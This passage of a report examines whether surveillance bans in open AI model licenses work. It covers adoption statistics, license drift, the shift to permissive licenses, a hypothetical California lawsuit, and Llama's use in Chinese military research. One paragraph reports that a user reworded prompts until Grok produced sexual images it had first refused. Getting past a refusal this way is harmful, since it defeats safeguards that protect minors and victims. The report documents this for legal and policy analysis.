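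Developers also edit the standard text. The DeepSeek V3 license follows the usual RAIL list but omits the item on law enforcement and immigration, as Seth Hays noted in a piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Hays reads the omission as a sign that DeepSeek sides with the Chinese authorities, though the company could have dropped the item for commercial reasons. DeepSeek has since stopped using that license for new models.

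Surveillance is a low priority in developers' usage policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* sorted the policies of thirty developers, as of April 2024, into 127 kinds of forbidden use. Twenty-six policies banned misinformation and 21 banned violations of privacy, but only seven named surveillance. All thirty banned illegal content, which may cover some unlawful spying but adds little to existing law. Developers of open models banned more uses on average than developers of closed ones, 24.5 compared with 20. One explanation the paper offers is that developers give up less by banning a use if they have no practical way to enforce the ban.

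### How many models carry them

The best early count comes from McDuff and colleagues. In January 2024, they used the programming interface of Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, to collect the license label of every model. They found 174,163 repositories (project pages with files, which anyone can create) with a license. RAILs covered 41,700 of them, or 24.0%, second only to Apache 2.0. Sixteen months earlier, RAILs had covered 209, about 1%.

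Much of this growth came from Stable Diffusion. Thousands of hobbyists adapted it and uploaded the results, which made text-to-image generators the most common type of model under these licenses. RAILs fell to fourth place, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons, when McDuff and colleagues ranked licenses by downloads. The count also relies on labels that uploaders chose themselves, and it is no evidence that anyone read the terms.

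A year later, McDuff and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAILs accounted for 12.1% of the licensed repositories, against 61.5% for standard open-source licenses. The share of RAILs had halved, although the number of repositories using them had nearly doubled to roughly 78,000. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 19.0% in April 2025, probably mostly because it used a broader category that includes licenses such as Llama's.

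Downloads give a better idea of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's complete download history and trained annotators' classifications of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads. Models whose license includes an acceptable-use policy received 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. The share going to models with no documented license rose from 17.3% in 2022 or earlier to 31.2% in 2025. The paper's discussion describes licenses with use conditions as becoming more common, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The share of models that require users to accept conditions or provide their details before downloading did grow.

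The 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues also studied the people who write these licenses. In March 2024 the team launched a website that generates a RAIL from ten mandatory and fifteen optional clauses. By May 2025 users had created 308 licenses, excluding obvious tests. About half of the users customized the list of clauses. More than half of the licenses covered a model, and almost half covered source code. Users most often chose the license type that limits a project to research.

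These numbers show that some developers want to restrict how people use their work, though not all in the same way. The numbers don't measure whether users comply. McDuff and colleagues found tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking", and they expect some developers to try instead to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks. Users of open weights can often undo such changes with further training.

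### License drift

A RAIL works only if later users receive its terms, and several studies have tested whether they do. Researchers use the term "license drift" for the disappearance of restrictions as people adapt models and build software on them.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses Hugging Face's records of which models were adapted from others to compare each adapted model's license with its parent's. The license had changed in about 15% of 320,065 such pairs, mostly from Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL terms to permissive or copyleft ones. Google's Gemma license was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, although it required everyone who passed the model on to include the original agreement.

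The 15% covers licenses of every kind, so it isn't the rate at which RAIL restrictions are dropped. Some of the changes may be accidental. About 30% of adapted models have descriptions with wording typical of automatic generation, and a developer who lets software fill in the page may never think about the license. Either way, the next user sees no ban on the page.

License restrictions seem to be lost much more often when models go into applications. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects whose code called popular Hugging Face models, excluding those that only mentioned a model in a comment. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the researchers' rules for compatible licenses. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a permissive license replaced a restricted AI license. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific license had such a license themselves.

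*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team with stricter data, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. Applications kept the model's AI-specific license in 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has an OpenRAIL license, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known license that used it had dropped the OpenRAIL label.

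These figures probably overstate how often people break the licenses. An application's license normally covers its own code, and a RAIL allows a programmer to publish that code under the MIT License as long as the model's terms still accompany the model. Many of these applications also contain no weights, only a line of code that downloads the model from its original page, where the RAIL is still in place, so the programmer may not have had to pass on its terms. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels rather than the full legal text.

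The figures do show that users of a finished application learn little about restrictions on the model inside it. Someone who installs a video-analysis program labeled with the MIT license has no reason to suspect that the model's own license forbids certain uses. License scanners rarely help because they were built for ordinary code. In the 2025 study, a prototype that included the rules of AI licenses could propose a compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, which suggests that most of the mismatches come from carelessness.

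Even a correctly labeled model may not include the license terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labeled with a standard permissive license and found that 95.8% lacked the license text. The study did not cover RAILs, but leaving out the text would do more harm there, because most programmers know roughly what the MIT license allows but cannot infer a list of a dozen forbidden uses from a label.

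### What developers disclose about enforcement

Little information about enforcement is public, even for hosted models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* reports that 10 of 14 companies in a 2024 transparency survey disclosed some general information about how they enforced their policies. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained enforcement decisions to users. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

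*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the next edition of that survey, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. How people use the models after release was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Three of the most influential developers of open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The index changed many of its indicators and added new companies, so part of the drop may reflect a harder test.

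Developers of open models could publish the number of complaints they received, letters they sent and licenses they ended, even though they can't report on use they never see. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether people are obeying a policy or nobody is checking.

### The return to permissive licenses

Since the start of 2025 several leading developers have dropped purpose restrictions from their new models. The table shows the main families.

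| Model family | Developer | License | Limits on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta | Meta's own community license | Yes, in an acceptable-use policy |
| Gemma | Google | Google's own terms up to Gemma 3; Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, from April 2026 | Yes up to Gemma 3, none in the license since |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Mostly Apache 2.0 | None in the license |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Its own license for the original V3; MIT since R1, from January 2025 | Yes for the original V3, none since |
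| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | None in the license; a short separate policy asks users to obey the law |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | MIT with one addition | None, but very large products must display the Kimi name |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | Nvidia's own license, then OpenMDW | None in OpenMDW |

OpenMDW is the newest of these licenses. The Linux Foundation developed it with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, and released version 1.1 in May 2026. It covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets, so users have permission whichever of these rights turn out to apply to weights. It requires little beyond attribution. According to TechTarget, Nvidia's switch to OpenMDW is the strongest sign so far that companies want it. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation thinks Nvidia wanted a simple license that would avoid questions from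 users.

Other developers have also changed licenses, though not all in the same direction. The Allen Institute for AI first published Dolma, a large collection of training text, under an ImpACT license, then moved it to a permissive one so that models trained on Dolma could be released under Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source license and back.

Competition for users explains much of this. Corporate lawyers are wary of unfamiliar terms, and Cooley warns clients that custom licenses for open models can limit anything from commercial use to the training of competing models. A developer that wants its model to become a standard has good reason to drop such terms, especially if it can't enforce them anyway. Chinese developers, who now publish mostly under permissive terms, added to the competition. Longpre and colleagues found that models from China received 17.1%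 of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, ahead of the United States for the first time.

Purpose restrictions are still in use. According to TechTarget, Stephen O'Grady of the research firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that 40 were not closed. Half of these had fully open weights, and the other half had published weights under more limited terms. Those limits may concern company size or commercial use rather than surveillance.

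This shift also weakens the remaining bans. An operator who wants a general model to describe what happens in security footage but finds Llama's policy inconvenient can choose a Qwen model that reads images and is licensed under Apache 2.0. Switching then takes an afternoon of testing. A ban has more effect on a model with no good substitute, but few open models stay in that position for long.

### Safety restrictions under the EU's open-source exemption

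European law gives developers no strong reason to drop a surveillance ban. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to document their models and inform the companies that build on them. These providers must still respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data, as Cooley explains. The exemption does not apply to the most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk.

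European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set out which licenses qualify. A license fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires separate permission once a product has a certain number of users. This rules out the FLUX Non-Commercial License and the Llama license, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

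The Commission is more tolerant of safety terms and accepts restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate, non-discriminatory and based on objective criteria. A model can therefore count as open source under the AI Act without meeting the Open Source Definition. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and nobody has yet tested a surveillance clause against them. A ban on identifying people in public without a legal basis would have a good chance of being accepted because it protects a fundamental right and applies to everyone, but a list of named companies like Lerna's would probably be rejected.

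## Whether a court would enforce a surveillance ban attached to model weights

No court appears to have ruled on a surveillance ban in a model license. But judges have decided most of the legal questions such a case would raise, in disputes over computer games, telephone directories and web scraping. A hypothetical lawsuit shows how far those decisions would help a developer.

Tarn, a developer in California, publishes the weights of a model that describes video and transcribes speech. The license grants rights "subject to" a list of restrictions, one of which forbids unlawful surveillance. Hallmere, another California company, builds the model into a device with cameras and microphones and sells it to landlords, some of whom record and search their tenants' conversations. A tenant finds one of the devices, a security researcher identifies the model inside, and Tarn sues Hallmere.

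Contractor and colleagues expected a developer in Tarn's position to have at least two claims, copyright infringement and breach of contract, and warned that anyone who relies on a license must be ready to litigate. Tarn would bring both claims, and for either it must show that Hallmere broke the ban. Hallmere could plausibly reply that it only sold the boxes and the landlords did the recording, so Tarn's clause would have to forbid helping others to spy as well as spying. Since the clause covers only *unlawful* surveillance, Tarn must also prove that the recordings were illegal. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, but a chat in a busy lobby may not count as confidential. The FLUX license bans surveillance whether or not it is lawful, so its developer would not have to prove illegality.

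### Copyright in the weights

US copyright protects original works by human authors. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that a telephone company had no copyright in an alphabetical list of its customers, however much work the list had taken. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. Both rulings make it harder for Tarn to claim copyright in its model's weights. Its staff chose the model's design, collected the training data and set up the training, but they didn't choose the weights, which are billions of numbers that an algorithm adjusted to reduce the model's errors.

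Tarn could compare the weights to compiled files, which copyright covers even though no person wrote them. But a compiler translates a program that somebody did write, while weights are not a translation of the training code. Tarn could also rely on its selection of the training data. A creative selection can give a dataset copyright protection, though it is hard to see how a court would find that selection in the finished weights.

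In a 2025 *Indiana Law Journal* article on AI terms of use, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley conclude that copyright mostly does not cover model weights or outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer has anything to license. If users don't need permission to copy the weights, they lose nothing when the developer withdraws permission. Chae and colleagues agree that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but note that no precedent settles the question. Beldiman (2026), in *From Software to Models*, also has serious doubts, and extends them to the ordinary open-source licenses that most models carry. Beldiman says developers keep using those licenses largely for strategic reasons, since an open release attracts outside improvements and a larger community of users.

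Tarn does own the copyright in the ordinary code it published alongside the weights. If Hallmere copied that code into its boxes, Tarn has an infringement claim that avoids the problem. Hallmere could prevent such a claim over future sales by writing its own code to run the model, which is now a small job for an AI coding tool.

Tarn would face the ownership question before reaching a judge, because a US developer must apply to register a work before suing over it. The Copyright Office refuses to register works without a human author. Tarn could still sue after a refusal, but the government's expert agency would already have ruled against it.

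### Weights in European courts

European courts have begun to rule on a different question, whether model weights contain infringing copies of training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, since ChatGPT could reproduce them in response to simple requests. The same court issued a preliminary ruling in July 2026 in a case over the music generator Suno. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) treats that ruling as a reason for companies to check the model files themselves for copyright risk.

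These cases are about whether weights contain other people's works. A win gives the songwriter a right to stop the model's distribution but gives the developer nothing. The cases may even discourage a developer from suing, because Tarn would have to prove what it owns, and Hallmere's lawyers would ask what went into the training data.

Tarn's own claim to the weights is not much stronger in Europe. EU copyright requires an author's "own intellectual creation". A separate EU database right protects a large investment in collecting data, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that investment in *creating* data does not count. Training creates the weights, so the database right probably does not cover them. British law is more promising because it gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever arranged for their creation, but in December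 2024 the government began consulting on abolishing that rule.

Tarn has a better contract claim in Europe. Ryanair sued a price-comparison site for taking its flight data after accepting terms that forbade this. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that if neither copyright nor the database right protects a database, EU database law leaves its owner free to restrict its use by contract. US courts might instead read the lack of copyright protection as a sign that Congress meant the material to be free for anyone to use.

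### Condition or covenant

Even if a judge accepts that Tarn has a copyright, Tarn still has to show that a breach of the surveillance ban infringes it. The leading case concerns Glider, a program sold by Michael Donnelly's company MDY that played World of Warcraft while the user was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, forbade such bots in its terms of use. It argued that players who used Glider lost their permission to use the game, and so infringed copyright whenever their computers copied it into memory.

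In *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010), which binds federal courts in California, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a game license's ban on bots was not copyright infringement. The judges treated the ban as a covenant, meaning a contractual promise. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) explains that a licensee infringes only by going beyond the license in a way that touches one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. The bot, Glider, did not alter or copy the game. The judges worried that software companies could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by making it a condition of the license.

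Running a model copies its weights into memory, so Tarn could make Blizzard's argument but would probably lose for the same reason. The words "subject to" help show that Tarn meant the ban as a condition, but *MDY* also requires the breach to involve one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Whom a landlord records has no connection with copying the model. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, by contrast, the defendant had broken terms about how to label and pass on the code, which those rights do cover.

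Tarn has a better argument because Hallmere ships a copy of the weights in every box. If the license allows distribution only for lawful purposes, Tarn can argue that each sale was an unlicensed distribution. A judge might accept this or might see it as another form of Blizzard's argument.

Tarn might have an easier claim over Hallmere's paperwork. If Tarn's license requires Hallmere to pass on the restrictions and Hallmere left them out of the box, the claim is much like Jacobsen's. But Hallmere could comply in future by adding a text file to each box, which would not stop the landlords from recording.

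### Whether Hallmere agreed to the license

A contract claim avoids both the copyright question and the MDY test if Hallmere made a contract. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied 86 AI tools and found that all of them came with terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree", even though only 0.2% of internet users opened the linked terms in research that Newman and Sawicki cite.

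Courts have declined to enforce terms that a user could easily miss. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court in New York refused to hold people to a software license whose only notice was below the download button. Two rulings in 2026 applied similar standards to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In August, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, as reported in Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), another California judge reached the same view in October, in a suit over subscription renewals by a user who had created his account in March 2025.

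These were attempts to hold consumers to a choice of court or arbitration, whereas Hallmere is a business whose engineers know that models have licenses. How it got the weights still matters. Some download pages make users log in and accept the terms first, which leaves a record of who accepted. Others let anyone download the files with one command, and the license is just another file in the folder. Tarn's contract claim is strong in the first case and doubtful in the second, so a developer who cares about its restrictions has good reason to require consent before the download.

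A signed contract would be better still, because it would remove the usual doubt about whether the defendant ever saw the terms. But nobody negotiates a license with every person who downloads an open model. Fastcase, a legal research company, has sued Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers, over a data license that allowed "internal research purposes". The parties disagree about what that phrase means. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) identifies whether it covers training AI models as a central question, and Alexi says that its use is consistent with the agreement.

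### Preemption

Hallmere would next argue that federal copyright law overrides Tarn's contract claim. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act blocks a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

The lack of copyright in the weights does not necessarily help Tarn. Courts often apply the first part of the test to the kind of material copyright covers, even when it fails to qualify for protection, as with a list of facts. Otherwise states could protect what Congress had decided to leave free.

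In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that forbade commercial use of telephone listings, even though the listings had no copyright after *Feist*. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling them. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy on disc at the consumer price and put the listings online despite the license inside the box. The court reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, while copyright restricts everyone.

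The Second Circuit in New York was less willing to enforce contract terms in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a song lyrics website, did not own the lyrics, but its terms forbade visitors to copy them for commercial use. It had hidden a pattern of apostrophes in its transcriptions and found the same pattern in Google's search results. The court still rejected Genius's contract claim because the alleged breach was simply copying. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes *ProCD* as the most famous of the many decisions that take the opposite view.

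That case, decided in May 2024, gave defendants a second argument. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts against its terms. Judge William Alsup in San Francisco found that, apart from the test in section 301, the claims over copying conflicted with the purposes of copyright law. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license, yet X was using its terms to keep others from copying those posts. *Blockbuster Ruling*, by Frankfurt Kurnit, quotes the description of X as wanting to "entrench its own private copyright system". Meeker (2024), in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, thought the opinion interesting for preemption generally as well as for scraping.

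Hallmere would say that Tarn is doing the same with a file nobody owns. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the claim in *Genius* depended entirely on copying, and Tarn lets anyone copy the weights. Tarn objects to the recording of tenants, and would have the same complaint if Hallmere had never made a second copy of the model.

Henderson and Lemley are skeptical of AI terms in general, but they expect terms against harmful uses to survive preemption more easily than terms that forbid customers to build competing models. Copyright law doesn't address spying, whereas a ban on competing models controls what others may do with the model's output, which is close to what copyright would do if it applied.

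Later rulings support the same conclusion but do not settle the matter. Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for collecting its users' posts to train them. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Trina Thompson, held that copyright law did not preempt any of Reddit's five claims. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she found extra elements in the user agreement's limits on methods of access and in Reddit's promises about its users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her description of "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access". Tarn is trying to enforce something close to this, a limit on purpose that protects the privacy of third parties.

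However, Thompson was deciding only which court should hear the case. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that federal judges must send a case back to state court if they have any doubt about their jurisdiction, and that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations. Anthropic raised preemption again in the state court in August. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reports that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule.

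In Reddit's other case, against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, a federal court in New York dismissed two state-law claims as preempted. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that both claims were essentially about unauthorized copying of posts. The two Reddit rulings differ mostly because Reddit complained about different things, which helps Tarn. Its contract claim would probably survive in California and has a fair chance in New York, as long as Tarn sues over the tenants and not over copying.

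### A copy from someone else's page

Hallmere might have downloaded the weights from a stranger who had adapted Tarn's model and uploaded it under a permissive license. If Tarn holds a copyright, the stranger could not grant more permission than Tarn had, and Hallmere may have infringed it even though it acted in good faith. If Tarn has no copyright, it can rely only on contract, and it has no contract with Hallmere.

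The reasoning in *ProCD* makes this gap hard to close. The court said the license would not affect someone who found a copy of the disc in the street. If Tarn claimed that its terms bind every later owner of the file, it would be claiming a right against the whole world, and a court would have much more reason to find preemption.

Tarn could still sue the stranger for failing to pass on the terms, if it could find the stranger and the stranger had agreed to them. It could also write to Hallmere and explain the restrictions, but the letter would not create a contract unless Hallmere accepted it, and Hallmere has little reason to accept because it already has the file. A company could therefore avoid the ban by getting the weights from someone who does not pass on the terms and declining any later request to accept them.

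### Damages and injunctions

Even if Tarn proves a breach of contract, it will struggle to show that the breach caused it a loss. Alsup dismissed part of X's case for lack of such a loss. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports his finding that under California law nobody can sue for a breach that caused no damage. New York allows nominal damages, often a dollar. A developer can set the damages in the license, but courts in both states may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to any likely loss.

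Copyright remedies are more useful. The owner can recover its own losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement. If Hallmere made $3 million from its boxes and a court attributed a fifth of that to the model, Tarn would receive $600,000. If Tarn had registered its copyright in time, it could instead choose statutory damages, which need no proof of loss and run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Because Tarn has only one model, it could get at most $150,000 in statutory damages, however many boxes Hallmere sold. A court can also order the destruction of infringing copies.

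Tarn would mainly seek an injunction ordering Hallmere to stop. A judge can grant one for breach of contract where money is a poor remedy, and Tarn's loss is hard to price, which helps its case. But Tarn would have to show that it, and not only the tenants, is likely to suffer harm, perhaps to its reputation. An injunction would also have a limited effect, because Hallmere could switch to a comparable model under Apache 2.0, and boxes already sold would keep working unless the order required Hallmere to recall or disable them.

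Losses from a third-party lawsuit are easier to prove. The Llama license, for instance, requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues Meta over their use of the model. If Tarn's license has such a clause, Hallmere would owe Tarn for its legal bills, but only if a tenant sued Tarn.

### The lawsuits that developers have brought

Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sought money or an injunction over a breach of its AI terms, although some had suspended accounts. That is no longer true of hosted models. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen access keys to make harmful images with DALL-E, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. The alleged theft and hacking gave Microsoft claims that did not depend on its terms of use.

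A suit that xAI filed in Texas in July 2026 is closer to Tarn's. The defendant, Terry Harwood, faces criminal charges in South Carolina for sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he opened accounts under false names and reworded his requests until Grok produced sexual images that it had at first refused to make. The company wants damages and a permanent ban from the service. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI also wants Harwood to pay its costs if his victims sue the company, under an indemnity clause in its terms. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* calls the suit the first known case by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced.

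Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) leaves open whether the lawsuit will have much effect. xAI filed it while victims and public authorities were pursuing the company itself over Grok's images. The two California rulings on Grok's sign-up screens could give Harwood a defense, depending on what he saw when he registered. Another xAI lawsuit concerns its terms but does not allege a forbidden use of Grok. It accuses Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, of suing the company in the wrong court, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

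xAI could describe Harwood's requests in detail because they had passed through its own computers. It says that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases. As of early December 2026, no developer of open weights is known to have sued anyone for a use that its license forbids, whether surveillance or anything else.

### Where the state steps in

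Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid. They argue that private terms can also discourage honest research and competition. California already has one law that regulates through model licenses, though not against surveillance.

The California AI Transparency Act covers providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their systems must place a hidden label identifying the provider and the system in the images, video and audio they create. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to keep the labeling intact. If a licensee changes the system so that it can no longer add the label, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning of the change. The legislature passed the act in 2024, and a later amendment moved its start to August 2, 2026.

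A provider that breaks the act faces a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Once the provider has revoked the license, the licensee must stop using the system. This duty comes from the statute, so it does not depend on who owns the weights, and the state attorney general or a city attorney can ask a court to enforce it. But the 96 hours begin only once the provider knows about the change, and a provider is unlikely to know about changes to downloaded weights. The revocation requirement is also hard to reconcile with Apache 2.0, which describes its copyright license as irrevocable. Hallmere's use of Tarn's model would fall outside the act, because the act covers generated media and Hallmere uses the model to transcribe real conversations.

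In August 2024 David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, sued the operators of sixteen websites that turned photographs of real women and girls into fake nude images. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, and they relied on open image models that people had adapted for pornography. Chiu sued on behalf of the people of California under the state's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers seek penalties and injunctions against businesses that break other laws, including those on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. He did not need to prove that the operators had broken a model's license or get help from the models' developers.

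In June 2025 Chiu's office announced a settlement with one operator, Briver, which agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction. By then ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. Some operators were abroad and hard to reach, and a developer would have had the same problem. But Chiu did not have to prove a copyright, a contract or a loss of his own. Hallmere advertises its boxes, so a city attorney could buy one and build a similar case on California's recording law, even if Tarn never sued.

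## Llama in Chinese military research and a surveillance tool

Developers of open weights have not gone to court over forbidden uses, but outsiders have found some that look forbidden. The two best-documented cases involve Meta's Llama models. In one, researchers linked to China's army built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. In the other, someone used ChatGPT to repair the code of a program that relied on Llama and apparently watched for protests abroad.

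### ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described the army-linked tool, ChatBIT, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, published in a journal of China's National University of Defense Technology. Two of the six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, and the others at two civilian universities. The team wanted a model that could answer questions about military information from public sources, and considered existing language models too prone to inventing facts. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA-13B, meaning they continued training the finished model on this specialized data.

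The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of the same Llama model. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which score how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on the four measures they reported. This is a small gain over one older model, and matching wording is a poor test of whether an intelligence report is accurate.

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters investigation (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), brought the paper to wide attention on November 1, 2024. The researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions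 of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. But Meta had already trained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, so the Chinese team needed only a small dataset to specialize it.

ChatBIT was one of several such projects. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviews a wider set of Chinese papers. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which raised the jamming strategy's score by roughly 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO used Llama 2 to control simulated troops.

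The papers on policing come closest to surveillance. They propose using Llama-based models to summarize incident reports and to draw on social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to help police decide where to respond first. Cheung reports that police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were studying these techniques. This is stronger evidence that police were interested than that they had a working system.

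Which terms the ChatBIT team broke depends on which Llama it used. Reuters called the base model Llama 2, but the paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B, and the release date Reuters gives, February 2023, is that of the first LLaMA. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which came with the first version, allowed only non-commercial research. It banned use for military purposes, biometric processing and surveillance, including surveillance research, in wording that also appears in the FLUX license. From Llama 2 on, Meta allowed commercial use and moved its bans to the acceptable-use policy, which doesn't name surveillance. The Yueqing project would clearly have broken the first license, but it is less certain whether it would have broken the later policy.

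Both sets of terms prohibited military use. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy." In another version of the story, Reuters quoted a Meta spokesperson calling the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The second statement undercuts the first because it treats the breach as unimportant.

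ChatBIT is an unusually good test of what happens after someone detects a violation, because the authors had published their names, their employers and the name of the model. Meta did not have to find the breach or identify the people behind it, but it still had few options, and Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers." The first LLaMA license ends automatically on any breach and sends disputes to courts in San Mateo County, California, but neither provision was much use against a military institute in Beijing. The team may never have accepted the license, since Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it and copies leaked online within about a week. There is no public sign that Meta sued anyone or demanded that the authors delete the model.

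### Meta's exception for US national security

On November 4, three days after the Reuters story, Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama was available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. He named fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, the drone maker Anduril and the data-analysis company Palantir. Another partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) described this as an approval Meta had granted despite the prohibitions in its own policy. Meta had probably planned the announcement before the Reuters story appeared, since three days is a short time to line up fourteen companies.

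Meta was within its rights, because a license is the owner's permission and the owner can give some users more permission than others. A military ban in a license therefore lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and the people targeted by a military or surveillance system have no say in it. A law against the same use would also bind Meta's preferred customers.

Meta can also make exceptions without announcing them. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives an email address for government agencies, their partners and others whose planned uses the Llama terms currently prohibit, and says that the company will consider requests "on a case-by-case basis." Finding Llama in a police department's software doesn't prove that the department has broken the terms, because Meta may have given it permission.

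### Whether the terms deterred lawful companies

A defender of usage restrictions could argue that the Chinese army is the wrong test, because nobody expected it to obey a California company's license. The terms may still have restrained companies that want to stay within the law. Meta's exception for American defense contractors gives this argument some support, since its approval would have meant little to contractors who felt free to ignore the ban.

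It is unclear how much the ban had held contractors back. Clegg's announcement does not show that any of them had dropped or postponed a project because of it. He wrote that Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its AI Factory, the company's in-house system for developing AI, and was using it to generate code, analyze data and improve business processes. Some of that work might not have counted as military use.

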